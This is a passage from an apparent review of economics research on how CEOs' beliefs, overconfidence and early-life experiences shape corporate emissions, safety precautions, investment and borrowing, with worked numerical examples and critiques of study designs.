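| CEO also chairs the board | 86 (39) | CEO does not chair the board | 33 (35) |
| CEO not near retirement | 65 (29) | CEO aged 64 to 66 | 99 (138) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a CEO's experience matters only if the CEO is powerful, because the estimates for powerful CEOs were statistically significant and those for weaker CEOs were not. But that doesn't show that the two groups differ. The estimates for CEOs who did and did not chair the board are 53 grams apart, and the standard error of that gap is about 52, so chance could easily explain it. For CEOs near retirement, whom they count as less powerful, the estimate is larger, though very imprecise.

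The evidence on outside attention is stronger, since the gaps for analysts and for the share index are both more than twice their standard errors. This fits the theory of managerial discretion if analysts and index investors push every CEO towards the same policy and leave less room for personal views. The gaps would also appear if firms that attract less attention emit more per dollar, because the same percentage cut would then remove more grams.

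### Disclosures, pledges, emissions and money

Neither study measured what firms spent, and carbon intensity is a poor guide to it. Suppose the cement maker emits 1 million tonnes a year on revenue of $2 billion, an intensity of 500 tonnes per $1 million. It could reach 450 in three ways:

- It could spend money on better kilns and cut emissions to 900,000 tonnes.
- It could sell a plant that emits 190,000 tonnes and brings in $200 million of revenue. The new owner would go on polluting, and the cement maker would receive cash.
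- It could raise its prices by a ninth. If customers bought the same amount, revenue would rise to $2.22 billion and emissions would not change.

Only the kilns require environmental spending. Zhang leaves for later work the question of whether CEOs reduce intensity by disposing of assets.

Disclosures, pledges and patents are even less direct measures of spending. A firm can disclose more about its emissions without cutting them. According to Wang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that firms became more open about environmental and social matters after nearby disasters. Those firms may have been concerned about the climate or just responding to investors' questions. A pledge commits a firm to a future cut that a later CEO may have to pay for. Patents for cleaner technology show that research succeeded but not how much it cost, and a firm may patent an invention it never installs.

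These outcomes don't have to move together. In Wang and colleagues' data, the CEOs whose firms emitted less did not get better environmental scores or overall ESG ratings. If the fall in emissions was real, the ratings did not reflect it. This is another reason to doubt that the studies of CSR scores in the previous section describe what firms physically did.

Wang and colleagues also found no change in return on assets or share returns, and take this as a sign that the cuts did not harm shareholders. The cuts may have cost little, but profits vary so much from year to year that the effect of a substantial environmental budget could go undetected.

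### Regulation, energy prices and credit

A firm may cut its emissions because a new law requires it or because fuel has become expensive, whatever its CEO believes. Zhang included a constant for each industry in each year, which accounts for laws and prices that affect a whole industry in the same way. It doesn't account for differences within an industry, such as between a steelmaker that relies on coal and one that relies on electricity. Wang and colleagues included separate constants for years and industries. They could therefore have attributed to CEOs a change that affected one industry at a particular time, such as cheap natural gas replacing coal in power stations.

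A CEO who wants cleaner equipment may be unable to borrow the money for it. *Managerial and financial barriers to the green transition* (De Haas, Martin and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of credit constraints and weak green management in 10,776 firms across 22 emerging markets. Green management covers practices such as setting environmental objectives, making a manager responsible for them and monitoring targets. It can serve as a rough proxy for awareness of climate change, although a firm may adopt the same practices because a large customer requires them.

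Credit constraints and weak green management both held back investment in machinery, equipment and vehicles that happened to be greener. For measures explicitly meant to reduce emissions and other pollution, green management mattered most and credit constraints mattered less. A firm that buys a new truck gets a better truck as well as lower emissions, while a filter on a chimney does little except reduce pollution. Spending on safety is more like the filter, for which money was the smaller obstacle. But management practices belong to the organisation and may outlast several CEOs, so we can't infer from this result how much the CEO's beliefs mattered.

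De Haas and colleagues estimate that carbon dioxide emissions were 4.5% higher because of credit constraints and 2.3% higher because of weak management. Where banks had to cut back more after the global financial crisis, industrial facilities' carbon emissions were still 5.6% higher a decade later. These figures describe whole areas, including many firms with neither problem, so they aren't directly comparable with the estimates for CEOs. Still, given these figures, it seems doubtful that extreme weather in a CEO's home town could cut emissions by 15%.

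Other researchers agree that finance matters. Kalantzis and Schweiger (2022) found that firms with better green management took more measures to limit climate change, while firms short of finance were less likely to take many. Unlike De Haas and colleagues, they found no significant difference in how much finance mattered for different types of green investment. *Credit supply and green investments* (2024) estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in credit supply makes a firm 2.7 to 4.7 percentage points more likely to make a green investment. *The role of financing constraints and environmental policy on green investment* (Lamp, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found that financing constraints reduced the likelihood of green investment by 2.5 percentage points even among large listed firms.

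These three studies recorded whether firms invested or how many measures they took, not how much they spent. They still show that a low environmental budget is weak evidence of a sceptical CEO. Anyone who infers beliefs from spending should first check whether the firm could have afforded more.

### What managers think capital costs

Managers' beliefs about their firm's cost of capital may matter more than their beliefs about the climate. The cost of capital is the yearly return that a firm's owners and lenders require on their money. Suppose a solar farm costs $100 million and earns $8 million a year indefinitely. With a cost of capital of 8.5%, those earnings are worth $8 million ÷ 0.085, or about $94 million, so the firm shouldn't build it. At 7.5%, they are worth about $107 million, so the firm should build it even if its CEO thinks global warming is a hoax.

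Managers have to estimate their firm's cost of capital. In *Climate Capitalists*, Gormsen, Huber and Oh (2024) collected these estimates from earnings calls between 2002 and 2023 and matched them with environmental scores from the rating agency MSCI for 729 firms in the United States and Europe. Until 2016, managers of greener and less green firms reported a similar cost of capital. After that, as investors put far more money into sustainable funds, the greener half of firms reported a cost about 1 percentage point lower on average.

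They also read 6,800 sets of presentation slides from 200 of the largest energy and utility firms, and found 53 firms that gave separate costs of capital for different divisions. After 2016, managers set the cost of capital about 1 percentage point lower for divisions such as wind and solar power than for coal and oil. Where a regulator had set the figure, green and other divisions did not differ significantly. Because these comparisons are between divisions of the same firm, the gap can't be explained by greener firms having better finances.

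Unlike the studies of weather, this one records what managers said they believed. Those beliefs seem to matter for investment, because firms that reported a higher cost of capital invested at a lower rate. Market data don't settle how green firms' cost of capital compares with that of other firms. Gormsen and colleagues compared 18 recent academic papers and found estimates ranging from 3.8 percentage points lower for green firms to 7.1 points higher. Two well-informed finance chiefs could therefore agree completely about the climate and still disagree about whether the solar farm is worth building.

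Gormsen and colleagues tested whether cheaper green capital affects firms' plans, using 573 observations of pledges to cut emissions. They estimated each sector's cost of green capital from its greener firms and its cost of "brown", or polluting, capital from the rest. Where brown capital cost 1 percentage point more and green capital 1 point less, firms pledged cuts about 18 percentage points larger.

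This comparison is less convincing than the one within firms. Food companies may find it easier to cut emissions than chemical companies do, which could make both their green investments less risky and their pledges larger. The pledges also ran for 1 to 92 years, with a median of about 11. Gormsen and colleagues reasonably used pledges because actual emissions before 2023 were unlikely to fully reflect the change in the cost of capital, but pledges don't show whether firms went on to cut their emissions.

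Oh, Huber and Gormsen (2025) do not claim to have proved that sustainable investors caused the fall in the perceived cost of green capital. In the 2025 version of the paper, they describe 2016 as when climate concerns surged among governments as well as investors. A manager who expects stricter laws may see green projects as safer, so regulation could explain part of the result.

Managers' own explanations for green decisions are also mixed. In a survey reported in the Association for Financial Professionals' *Does Green Capital Lead to Green Decisions*, 36% of respondents said they made green decisions for strategic or non-financial reasons. The most important of these reasons was the company's mission, followed by customers and branding, then employees. Another 24% cited regulation and compliance. A company's mission might reflect its CEO's belief about the danger of climate change, but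 most of the other reasons would apply equally to a CEO who did not believe in that danger.

### Testing beliefs directly

An experiment could separate belief from these other influences. Researchers can give information about climate change to a randomly chosen group of retail investors, people who invest their own savings, and compare what they buy with what a group without the information buys. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average in their politics, wealth and past experience. To do the same with executives, researchers would have to ask many CEOs what they believe, brief a randomly chosen half, ask again, and then track their firms' environmental spending for several years.

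It would be much harder to do with CEOs. An investor can buy a different fund the same afternoon, on her own authority. A CEO has to persuade a board and may wait years for the next factory to need replacing. There are also fewer CEOs to study. Zhang's main estimate was 13.7% of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% level, by comparing two groups once, an experimenter would need

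$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.137^2} \approx 835$$

The study would need about 1,670 CEOs across all groups, more than twice as many as Zhang studied. If a briefing had only half as large an effect, the number needed would quadruple. Comparing each firm with its own past emissions would reduce that number, because most firms' emissions change slowly.

The experimenter would also have to ask the CEOs separately how much damage they expect from climate change and how much they expect their firms to have to pay for it. A briefing on melting ice might lead the head of the cement company to expect a carbon tax, and she might then buy the new kilns without caring any more than before about the people the emissions harm. She might cancel the order if the government announced that there wouldn't be a tax.

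## Overconfidence and underinvestment in precaution

Many researchers have tried to infer what CEOs believe about their own firms, usually from what the CEOs do with their stock options. If a CEO keeps much more of her wealth in the company than is prudent, she presumably expects its shares to rise. If she is also too optimistic about accidents, she may spend too little on preventing them. But most research on overconfidence deals with investment and takeovers, and only a few studies deal with anything like precaution.

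### Two kinds of overconfidence

An executive can overestimate how well things will turn out or how precisely she can predict them. Malmendier and Tate (2015), in *Behavioral CEOs*, describe a survey by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey that shows the second kind of overconfidence. For ten years, US finance chiefs gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. Only 36% of the actual returns fell inside those ranges.

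Overestimating the precision of one's own knowledge can be very dangerous when the harm is rare. Suppose the daily peak pressure in a chemical tank follows a bell curve with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10, and the tank bursts above 120. The chance of a burst on a given day is about 2.3%. An executive who knows the average but thinks the standard deviation is 5 will put the chance at about 1 in 30,000. She underestimates the danger by a factor of about 700 without being optimistic about the typical day.

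Stock options reveal little about this second kind of error. An option lets its holder buy shares at a fixed price, so she gains if the share price soars and can leave the option unused if the price collapses. Options are therefore worth more when prices swing widely, and an executive who underestimates the swings will see less reason to keep hers. For this reason, Malmendier and Tate claim to measure only whether executives overestimate their own skill and the returns it will bring.

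### Why overconfident CEOs follow the cash

It seems obvious that overconfident CEOs will invest too much. Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, showed that it also depends on where the money comes from. In their model, a CEO tries to do her best for the existing shareholders. Investing an amount $I$ will return $R(I)$ on average, but she expects $(1+\Delta)R(I)$, where $\Delta$ measures her overconfidence. With an interest rate of zero, she should invest until the last dollar returns exactly one dollar. If she has plenty of cash, she instead continues until

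$$R'(I) = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

where $R'(I)$ is the true return on the last dollar. For example, suppose that investing $I$ million dollars returns $20\sqrt{I}$ million. The best choice is to invest \$100 million and get back \$200 million. A CEO who overestimates returns by 20% will invest \$144 million. She expects \$288 million but gets \$240 million, so the shareholders gain \$96 million when they could have gained \$100 million.

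Now suppose that she has only \$121 million in cash, cannot borrow, and runs a firm whose existing assets are worth \$100 million. After she invests the cash, investors will value the firm at \$320 million, and she will value it at \$364 million. She thinks each dollar raised by selling new shares would cost existing shareholders about \$1.14, but she expects the next dollar of investment to return only \$1.09, so she sells no shares and invests only the \$121 million. If the firm earned another \$9 million, she would invest that too. A CEO with accurate beliefs would invest \$100 million in both cases.

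In this example, a shortage of cash helps shareholders because it keeps the CEO's investment closer to the right amount. But an overconfident CEO can also invest too little if she overvalues the firm's existing assets even more than its new projects. If the firm had \$64 million in cash and she believed its existing assets were worth twice their true value, she would refuse to sell shares even though the next dollar invested would actually return \$1.25.

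The model therefore implies that overconfident CEOs' investment depends more on how much cash comes in, especially at firms that would have to issue shares to raise more. These CEOs don't necessarily always invest more.

### Using stock options to measure confidence

A CEO's salary, reputation and shareholding all depend on one company. She usually can't sell her options or bet against the company's shares, so it is prudent to use the options once she is allowed to, sell the shares and put the money elsewhere. If an option lets her buy a share for \$100 when the price is \$140, it is 40% "in the money", and using it brings an immediate profit of \$40.

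Malmendier and Tate studied 477 large US firms that had appeared repeatedly on *Forbes* lists, using data from 1980 to 1994. Their most widely used measure, Longholder, counts a CEO as overconfident if she ever kept an option until its final year. Of 661 CEOs, 85 met this definition. Options typically lasted ten years, and CEOs could exercise them for at least the last five. The median option kept until its final year was 253% in the money, like an option to buy at \$10 when the shares trade at \$35.30.

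They also used two other measures. Holder 67 identifies CEOs who at least twice kept options that were more than 67% in the money in the fifth year. Net Buyer identifies CEOs who bought company shares in more years than they sold them during their first five years in the data. The correlation between Longholder and Holder 67 was only 0.25, and Net Buyer was only weakly related to either.

For each extra dollar of cash flow, firms whose CEOs were overconfident by the Holder 67 measure raised capital spending by about 23 cents more than other firms. By the Longholder measure, the difference was 13 cents when Malmendier and Tate let sensitivity to cash flow vary by firm. They then divided the firms into five groups by how much they depended on issuing shares. The difference was about 50 cents in the most dependent group and not statistically significant in the other four, much as the model predicts.

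The effect was smaller in a later test of 2,341 firms with data up to 2012. Overconfident CEOs invested only 1 to 2 cents more per dollar of cash flow than other CEOs, or nearly 5 cents more at firms without a good credit rating. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the test used cash flow from the same year as the investment instead of the year before. About 40% of CEOs in the newer data counted as overconfident, possibly because companies had begun to pay CEOs much more in options, which gave them more chances to hold an option too long and be classified that way. The original result probably exaggerates how much overconfidence affects a typical firm's spending today.

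Malmendier and Tate also studied the sudden rise in borrowing costs in late 2007, using firms that had a lot of long-term debt to repay in 2008 and could not have timed those repayments to suit the crisis. In one version, limited to firms with at least 30% of their long-term debt due that year, quarterly capital spending fell from about 8.1% of the firm's capital to 5.6% under overconfident CEOs and rose from 5.5% to 6.0% under the others. This is better evidence about cause and effect, but that version covers only 32 firms, and the difference was significant only at the 10% level. If better valves come out of the same capital budget, an overconfident CEO might postpone them in a credit squeeze because she refuses to pay what lenders ask.

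### Other reasons to keep options

Inside information doesn't easily explain why some CEOs kept their options past the Holder 67 threshold. If they knew something that investors didn't, they should have done better than the market. Malmendier and Tate compared what these CEOs earned with what they would have earned by exercising their options earlier and buying an S&P 500 fund. The CEOs came out ahead only about 46% of the time. The cash-flow result was also just as strong among the CEOs who had lost money by waiting.

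Delaying exercise also postpones income tax. This gives a CEO a reason to keep her options, but not to buy more shares, and it doesn't explain why her company's investment would follow its cash flow. She might be trying to show investors that she has faith in the firm, though Malmendier and Tate note that analysts and the financial press pay little attention to when executives exercise their options. She might also be procrastinating, but more than 68% of the Longholders had made other trades in their holdings of company stock during the two years before the option's final year.

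Tax, loyalty and inside information could each explain some CEOs' behaviour, even if none explains the average result. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, add that some boards require executives to hold their shares and options until retirement. A CEO under such a rule would look overconfident regardless of her beliefs.

Kaplan and colleagues checked whether the measure captures a psychological trait, using assessments by the consulting firm ghSMART. The firm had interviewed more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs for about four hours each and rated them on 30 characteristics. Sixty-seven of the candidates ran public companies, and nine of those were Longholders. The nine scored lower on listening, openness to criticism, organisation, analytical skill and calmness under pressure, among other things. Psychologists have found several of these weaknesses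 in overconfident people.

The results also suggest that Longholders may be less able managers. A weak manager might keep an option too long because she can't work out when to exercise it, and might base the year's investment on the cash available. Investment did follow cash more closely under less able CEOs. The effect of Longholder remained when Kaplan and colleagues controlled for ability, so the measure seems to capture something besides ability. Still, the interviewers never rated overconfidence itself, and nine people is a very small group. For precaution, the low scores for listening may matter as much as the optimism, because executives usually learn about hazards such as a leaking valve from someone else.

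### From investment to precaution

Malmendier and Tate's model deals with projects that make money, but the same error can affect projects that prevent losses. Suppose an accident would cost a firm \$100 million. The true chance of one is 5% a year, but the CEO believes it is 1%. A new safety system costs \$1.5 million a year and would halve the chance. Its expected benefit is 2.5% of \$100 million, or \$2.5 million a year, so the firm should buy it. The CEO thinks the benefit is 0.5% of \$100 million, or \$500,000 a year, so she refuses.

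Suppose a CEO would buy a safety system if she thought the chance of an accident was above 3%. If she is mildly overconfident and puts the chance at 4% when it is actually higher, she still buys the system. Overconfidence changes what a firm spends only when it lowers the CEO's estimate below a threshold like this, so an overconfident CEO is most likely to skip precautions that are only just worth their cost.

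A CEO who underestimates the chance of an accident learns slowly from experience. If she puts it at 1% a year and the true figure is 5%, the firm still has a 60% chance of going ten years without an accident. She can easily take those ten years as proof that she was right, though they are only weak evidence for her estimate. She may also credit them to her own management when they were mostly luck.

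A CEO can neglect precaution even if she judges the danger correctly. Suppose she knows that the chance of an accident is 5% but has only \$1.5 million left to spend. She could buy the safety system or open a sales office that would bring in \$2 million. The safety system is the better choice. But if she overestimates the office's revenue by 50%, she will expect \$3 million and choose the office.

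Overconfidence could also lead a CEO to spend more on safety. Suppose she puts the chance of a \$100 million accident at 2% and is considering a safety system that costs between \$1 million and \$2 million. She would normally refuse it, since halving the risk would save only \$1 million on average. But if she is so confident in her engineers that she expects their system to eliminate the risk, she will think it saves \$2 million and buy it. The effect depends on whether she overestimates the safety of the existing plant or the benefit of the improvement.

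Financial incentives are a clumsy way to correct this kind of mistake. Malmendier and Tate say that paying an overconfident CEO in shares won't help much, because she already thinks she is maximising their value. They recommend active monitoring by the board, which works only if the directors don't share her optimism. Making the firm pay more for accidents would work if the increase were large enough, but to get the CEO in the first example to buy the system, a regulator would have to raise the cost of an accident from \$100 million to more than \$300 million. Convincing her that the chance of an accident is 5% would also get her to buy it, without any fine.

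### Gold miners' hedges

Gold mining companies can hedge against a fall in the gold price by agreeing today on a price for next year's gold. This works rather like insurance, because the company gives up the gain from a price rise in return for protection from a fall. *Managerial Overconfidence and Corporate Risk Management* (Adam, Fernando and Golubeva, 2012) studied 92 North American gold mining companies from 1989 to 1999, using a quarterly survey that recorded their hedges in detail.

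Many managers changed their hedges according to where they thought the gold price was going. For example, a manager who usually hedges half of next year's production might cut this to a fifth because she expects gold to rise. If it does, the company earns more than it would have with a steady hedge, and Adam and colleagues count the difference as a speculative gain. These gains averaged about zero, so the managers as a group had no real skill at predicting the price.

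Overconfident people tend to credit successes to skill and blame failures on bad luck. Managers who think this way would be expected to speculate more after a gain but not less after a loss. Adam and colleagues found this pattern. When speculative gains were one standard deviation larger, the change in one-year hedges the next quarter was larger by about 22.5% of the average change. Losses didn't lead managers to speculate less, and for one-year hedges, bigger losses went with more speculation.

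A successful bet also leaves the company with more money to bet with, but the result held when Adam and colleagues controlled for firms' available cash and financial strength. The more serious limitation is that the study measured how much hedges changed, not how large they were. A manager who grew more sure of her forecasts might have hedged far too much in one quarter and far too little in the next. Adam and colleagues also inferred overconfidence from how managers reacted as a group, without identifying which CEOs were overconfident. So the study supports the idea that a lucky run makes managers bolder in how they hedge, but it doesn't show that overconfident managers buy less protection overall.

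### Lending before a crisis

A bank protects itself by turning away risky borrowers and limiting its own borrowing. Both precautions cost money in good years, when most of the rejected borrowers would have repaid. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *CEO overconfidence and financial crisis*, found that US banks with overconfident CEOs were more likely to relax these precautions before the crises of 1998 and 2007–2009.

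*CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis* found large differences between banks with overconfident CEOs and other banks from 1994 to 2009, according to a summary by Lin (2016), one of the paper's four researchers. The table shows these differences.

| Outcome | Overconfident CEO | Other CEO |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in loans, non-crisis years | 15.0% | 10.4% |
| Yearly growth in real estate loans, non-crisis years | 18.1% | 6.6% |
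| Banks that changed CEO, crisis years | 25.9% | 15.8% |
| Banks that failed, crisis years | 10.4% | 4.2% |

The banks with overconfident CEOs also had more loans go bad once a crisis began. This is the closest case in the literature to the precaution example, since these banks gave up protection in good years and were worse off for it later. The CEOs often lost their own jobs, which makes it less likely that they were knowingly taking risks with other people's money.

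The measure of overconfidence is less convincing here than in the original study. Ho and colleagues counted a CEO as overconfident from the first time she kept options more than 100% in the money, provided she did so at least twice. An option gets that far into the money only if the share price doubles. Fast lending can push up a bank's shares during a boom, so the lending itself might have helped put the CEO in the overconfident group. Malmendier and Tate warn about this type of measure for the same reason and advise researchers to control carefully for share returns.

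Another problem is that some banks may keep selecting overconfident CEOs. Banks that had overconfident CEOs in 1997 were still likely to have them before the 2007 crisis, despite heavy losses in between. Lin's explanation is that banks with an aggressive culture tend to hire such CEOs. If so, replacing the CEO might change little, because the board would probably choose a similar person. The pattern may also have outlasted the 2007 crisis. In *Déjà Vu*, Lai, Liu and Wang (2023) found that banks with overconfident CEOs were more likely to approve mortgages for risky borrowers in the years after it.

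### Social responsibility and accidents

In *How CEO hubris affects corporate social (ir)responsibility*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2015) looked at conduct that affects other people. They argued that CEOs with more hubris, meaning exaggerated self-confidence, do less for corporate social responsibility (CSR) and more often behave irresponsibly. In data on S&P 1500 firms from 2001 to 2010, they found that the link between hubris and CSR was weaker where firms depended more on outsiders for resources, for example because they had few spare resources or faced an uncertain and competitive market.

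One of the researchers explained the reasoning in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school magazine. A firm that treats its neighbours and employees well can call on their goodwill if it gets into trouble. A CEO who can't imagine getting into trouble sees no need for that goodwill, so she spends less on earning it. That is the same mistake as refusing the safety system, and it would reduce CSR even if she cared about the neighbours as much as other CEOs do.

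Hubris is different from narcissism. *The differential effects of CEO narcissism and hubris on corporate social responsibility* (Tang, Mack and Chen, 2018) found that narcissistic CEOs did more CSR, while CEOs with hubris did less. The results don't show whether firms led by CEOs with hubris had more accidents.

However, *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents* reports significantly fewer industrial accidents at firms with overconfident CEOs. The proposed reason is that these CEOs invest more in equipment and research, which makes workplaces safer as a side effect. For example, a CEO might refuse to spend \$1.5 million on valves for an old plant but spend \$40 million on a new plant because she expects sales to boom. The new plant has better valves, so accidents fall even though she still underestimates the danger.

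Regulations that restrained overconfident CEOs' investment also weakened the link with accidents, which supports this explanation. But the link was strongest in firms that were short of cash and capital, where overconfident CEOs supposedly kept investing when others stopped. This is hard to reconcile with Malmendier and Tate's finding that overconfident CEOs cut investment more when credit became expensive in 2007. Both could be true if the two studies examined different kinds of shortage, but nobody seems to have checked.

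Researchers who studied CEOs' childhoods and workplace safety take a less favourable view, listing overconfidence in Claims Journal (2026) among the often harmful influences on safety policies. This is a passing remark about earlier work, so it carries less weight than a direct test. However, fewer accidents under overconfident CEOs wouldn't show that they take precautions seriously. The side effect of investing in new equipment can only help where the equipment is both more productive and safer. It wouldn't help with a precaution that doesn't raise output, such as a second inspector on the night shift.

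### Innovation

Overconfidence also has advantages for shareholders. Malmendier and Tate cite two studies, Galasso and Simcoe (2011) and Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), which found that firms with overconfident CEOs were generally better at innovation, especially in competitive and innovative industries. Most people dislike risk, so a CEO with accurate beliefs may turn down research projects that would be good bets for the firm, and some overconfidence can cancel out that caution.

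Overconfidence could help precaution where the best protection doesn't exist yet. An overconfident CEO might pay for research into a tank that can't burst, a project a more realistic CEO would consider hopeless. But she might also put off buying safety valves that are already for sale, because she expects the new tank to be ready next year.

Boards seem to understand the advantages of overconfidence. Malmendier and Tate describe research by Banerjee and colleagues (2015), who found that overconfident executives were more likely than others to become CEOs, and that firms chose them when heavy investment was likely to be profitable. Campbell and colleagues (2011) found that boards were less likely to dismiss moderately optimistic CEOs than very optimistic or very pessimistic ones. But the level of optimism that is best for shareholders may be too high for everyone else. If an accident would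 mostly harm people outside the firm, a board that looks only at profits has little reason to correct a CEO who underestimates its likelihood.

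## Early experience and executives' appetite for risk

Stock options show what a CEO thinks of her company after she has joined it, so the company's success may have caused the confidence that researchers attribute to her. Facts about her early life avoid this problem. If a flood hit her home town when she was nine, her firm can't have caused it forty years later. But the board may still have chosen her because the flood made her cautious, so studying early experience doesn't rule out selection.

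To conclude that a childhood flood changed how much a firm borrows, a researcher has to accept four premises:

1. The flood changed the person, who would otherwise have had a different attitude to risk.
2. The change lasted until she became CEO.
3. The board did not hire her for that attitude.
4. The firm followed her, so its borrowing changed because of what she wanted.

Most studies observe only the event and the firm's accounts, not the steps between them. They support some of the premises much better than others.

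### Whether the experience changed the person

People choose many of their experiences, so someone who learns to fly may already have enjoyed danger. Researchers therefore prefer to study experiences that come mostly by chance, such as natural disasters in childhood.

Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, studied 1,508 US-born CEOs of S&P 1500 firms between 1992 and 2012. For each CEO, they measured the share of the birth county's population killed by floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters when the CEO was aged 5 to 15. About 30% of the CEOs came from counties with no such deaths. The 10% from the counties with the highest death rates formed the "extreme" group, and the other 60% or so the "moderate" group.

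Bernile and colleagues expected the direction of a disaster's effect to depend on how bad the disaster was, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that an experience pushes everyone in the same direction. A child who comes through a mild disaster may learn that danger is survivable, while one who sees many neighbours die may learn to fear it. The table compares firms in each group with firms whose CEOs had no exposure. Leverage is the share of a firm's financing that comes from debt.

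| Outcome | Average | Moderate exposure | Extreme exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 25.4% | 3.3 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Chance of trying to buy another listed company in a year | 30% | 6.1 points higher | 8.1 points lower |
| Yearly volatility of the share price | 35% | 3.7 points higher | 3.6 points lower |

Parents who don't mind risk may choose to live where disasters are more common, so Bernile and colleagues controlled for the death rate from disasters since 1900 in the county each CEO came from, along with the CEO's state and year of birth. They also compared CEOs from counties that had a major disaster with CEOs of a similar age from unaffected counties within 100 miles. The CEOs from the affected counties ran more cautious firms. This is good evidence that severe disasters make people cautious, but it doesn't test whether mild ones make people bold.

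The evidence about mild disasters has other weaknesses. A single death in ten years was enough to put a county in the moderate group, and in a county of a million people most children would never have heard of it. One of the estimates is also too large to take literally. The chance of bankruptcy was about 2 percentage points higher in the moderate group than in the extreme group, when the average chance was 1%. If firms run by the 60% of CEOs in the moderate group had a chance of 2% or more, the average would be at least 1.2% even if no other firm went bankrupt.

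The military draft also left some future CEOs' early experience to chance. *Overconfidence and Early-life Experiences*, by Malmendier, Tate and Yan, covers 285 CEOs of large US firms, 64 of whom had served in the military. Compared with their predecessors or successors at the same firm, the CEOs who had served ran firms with more leverage, by about 13% of the average level. For veterans of the Second World War the difference was about 25%, so a firm that would normally have leverage of 20% would have 25%. People who volunteer may be bold to begin with, but many of the men who served in that war were drafted, so the larger effect among them is evidence that service changed people.

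Malmendier and colleagues also studied CEOs born between 1920 and 1929, who grew up during the Great Depression. Interest payments reduce a firm's tax bill, so a profitable firm can usually save money by borrowing up to a point. Firms run by these CEOs scored 13% above the average on a measure of how much more a firm could have borrowed before the tax savings began to shrink. The CEOs also didn't issue shares to make up for borrowing less, which suggests that they disliked outside finance in general.

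CEOs born in the 1920s did not choose when they were born, but their whole generation went through the Depression, so there is no one of the same age to compare them with. Men born in that decade were also the right age to fight in the Second World War, and fighting supposedly had the opposite effect on them. A disaster that hits only some counties is much more informative, because researchers can compare CEOs of the same age who did and did not live through it.

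Other research associates military service with caution. Slate (2012) reported that Efraim Benmelech and Carola Frydman had found less fraud at companies run by former soldiers, but also lower returns. The published version, *Military CEOs* (2015), found that these CEOs invested less than others, and found no link between military service and profitability or market value. Veterans therefore seem bold about debt but careful about investment and the law, so "appetite for risk" may be too simple a description of what military service changes.

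Among the life events in these studies, the sex of a child is the closest to random. In *Shaped by Their Daughters*, Henrik Cronqvist and Frank Yu (2017) found that corporate social responsibility ratings were about 9% higher, relative to the median firm, when the CEO had a daughter. The difference was largest for diversity. However, the chance of having at least one daughter depends on the number of children: it is 50% with one child, 75% with two and about 88% with three. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of large families for an effect of daughters. Comparing CEOs whose first child was a girl with those whose first child was a boy largely solves this problem.

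Having a daughter would presumably change a CEO's values more than her attitude to risk. But a better diversity score is weak evidence that the firm would pay to protect its neighbours from a leak.

### Whether the change lasted

None of these studies measured people's attitudes both in their youth and when they were running a company. Their conclusion that the change lasted is an inference from a pattern in firms' accounts decades later. Malmendier and colleagues also checked how the press described CEOs. Newspapers used words such as "cautious" and "frugal" more often for CEOs from the Depression generation and less often for those with military experience. Only the military result remained statistically significant after controls for age and the amount of coverage.

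An experience may also have a lasting effect through what it led to, such as a different first job. Schoar and Zuo (2011), in *Shaped by Booms and Busts*, studied CEOs who entered the labour market during a recession. Able graduates may wait for the economy to recover before looking for work, so Schoar and Zuo used the year each person turned 24, the most common age for a first job, instead of the year they actually started. In a sample of 4,152 CEOs, those who had turned 24 in a recession invested less in plant and in research than other CEOs of the same firm, kept overheads lower and borrowed less. Their firms' return on assets was no different.

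Schoar and Zuo had nearly complete career histories for 2,058 of the CEOs. Those in the recession group more often started out in private or small firms. They became CEOs about a year and a half sooner than their peers, but at firms that were about 20% smaller. When Schoar and Zuo accounted for the characteristics of the first job, the differences in careers shrank by 20% to 50%. A young manager at a small firm in a bad year may learn to manage with little money and keep doing so later.

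She may also have learned that credit can disappear suddenly, or come to dislike owing money. Malmendier and colleagues say that past experience might work through either beliefs or preferences, and they don't try to separate the two.

The recession study also contains less independent information than its sample of 4,152 CEOs suggests. Everyone born in the same year faced the same economy at 24, so the sample covers only a few dozen birth years and a handful of recessions. If the people who turned 24 in two or three of those recessions were unusual for some other reason, the result could be misleading.

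### Whether boards hired for it

Companies don't hire executives at random, so studying even a random experience, such as living through a flood as a child or having a daughter, can't rule out selection.

In Bernile and colleagues' data, 67% of CEOs had lived through a fatal disaster as children, compared with 68% of other Americans, so disasters don't seem to affect who becomes a CEO. They could still affect which CEO runs which firm, so Bernile and colleagues looked at changes of CEO whose timing the board didn't control. The old and new CEOs differed in their exposure in only 41 of these cases. Leverage rose by about 2 percentage points more when the new CEO was the bolder type than when she was the more cautious type, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Bernile and colleagues acknowledge that the boards still picked the successors.

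Boards may well have noticed these differences. Malmendier and colleagues' Depression result was less robust when they compared CEOs of the same firm. They suggest that a board can easily match a CEO's generation to the firm's preferences, whereas overconfidence is harder to see in advance. In *Recession CEOs Have an Edge*, Schoar and Zuo (2016) report that share prices rose when firms announced the appointment of a CEO who had started out in a recession. They take this as a sign that such people are in short supply. It also suggests that investors can recognise such CEOs, and a board that has interviewed the candidate should be able to do so at least as well. In a summary of the disaster study, Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2016) advised boards to consider candidates' early lives when judging whether they suit the company.

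Schoar and Zuo found no significant change in firms' policies in the year before a recession CEO arrived. They conclude that even if the board wanted different policies, it needed a recession CEO to carry them out. That fits what Fee and colleagues found about changes of CEO in general.

### Whether the firm followed

A firm's debts can stay high for years after the CEO who ran them up has left, so Bernile and colleagues looked at new borrowing, which was decided while the current CEO was in charge. The average firm borrowed 69 cents of each dollar it needed beyond what it earned. CEOs with extreme disaster exposure borrowed about 15 cents less per dollar than those with no exposure, and CEOs with moderate exposure borrowed about 5 cents more.

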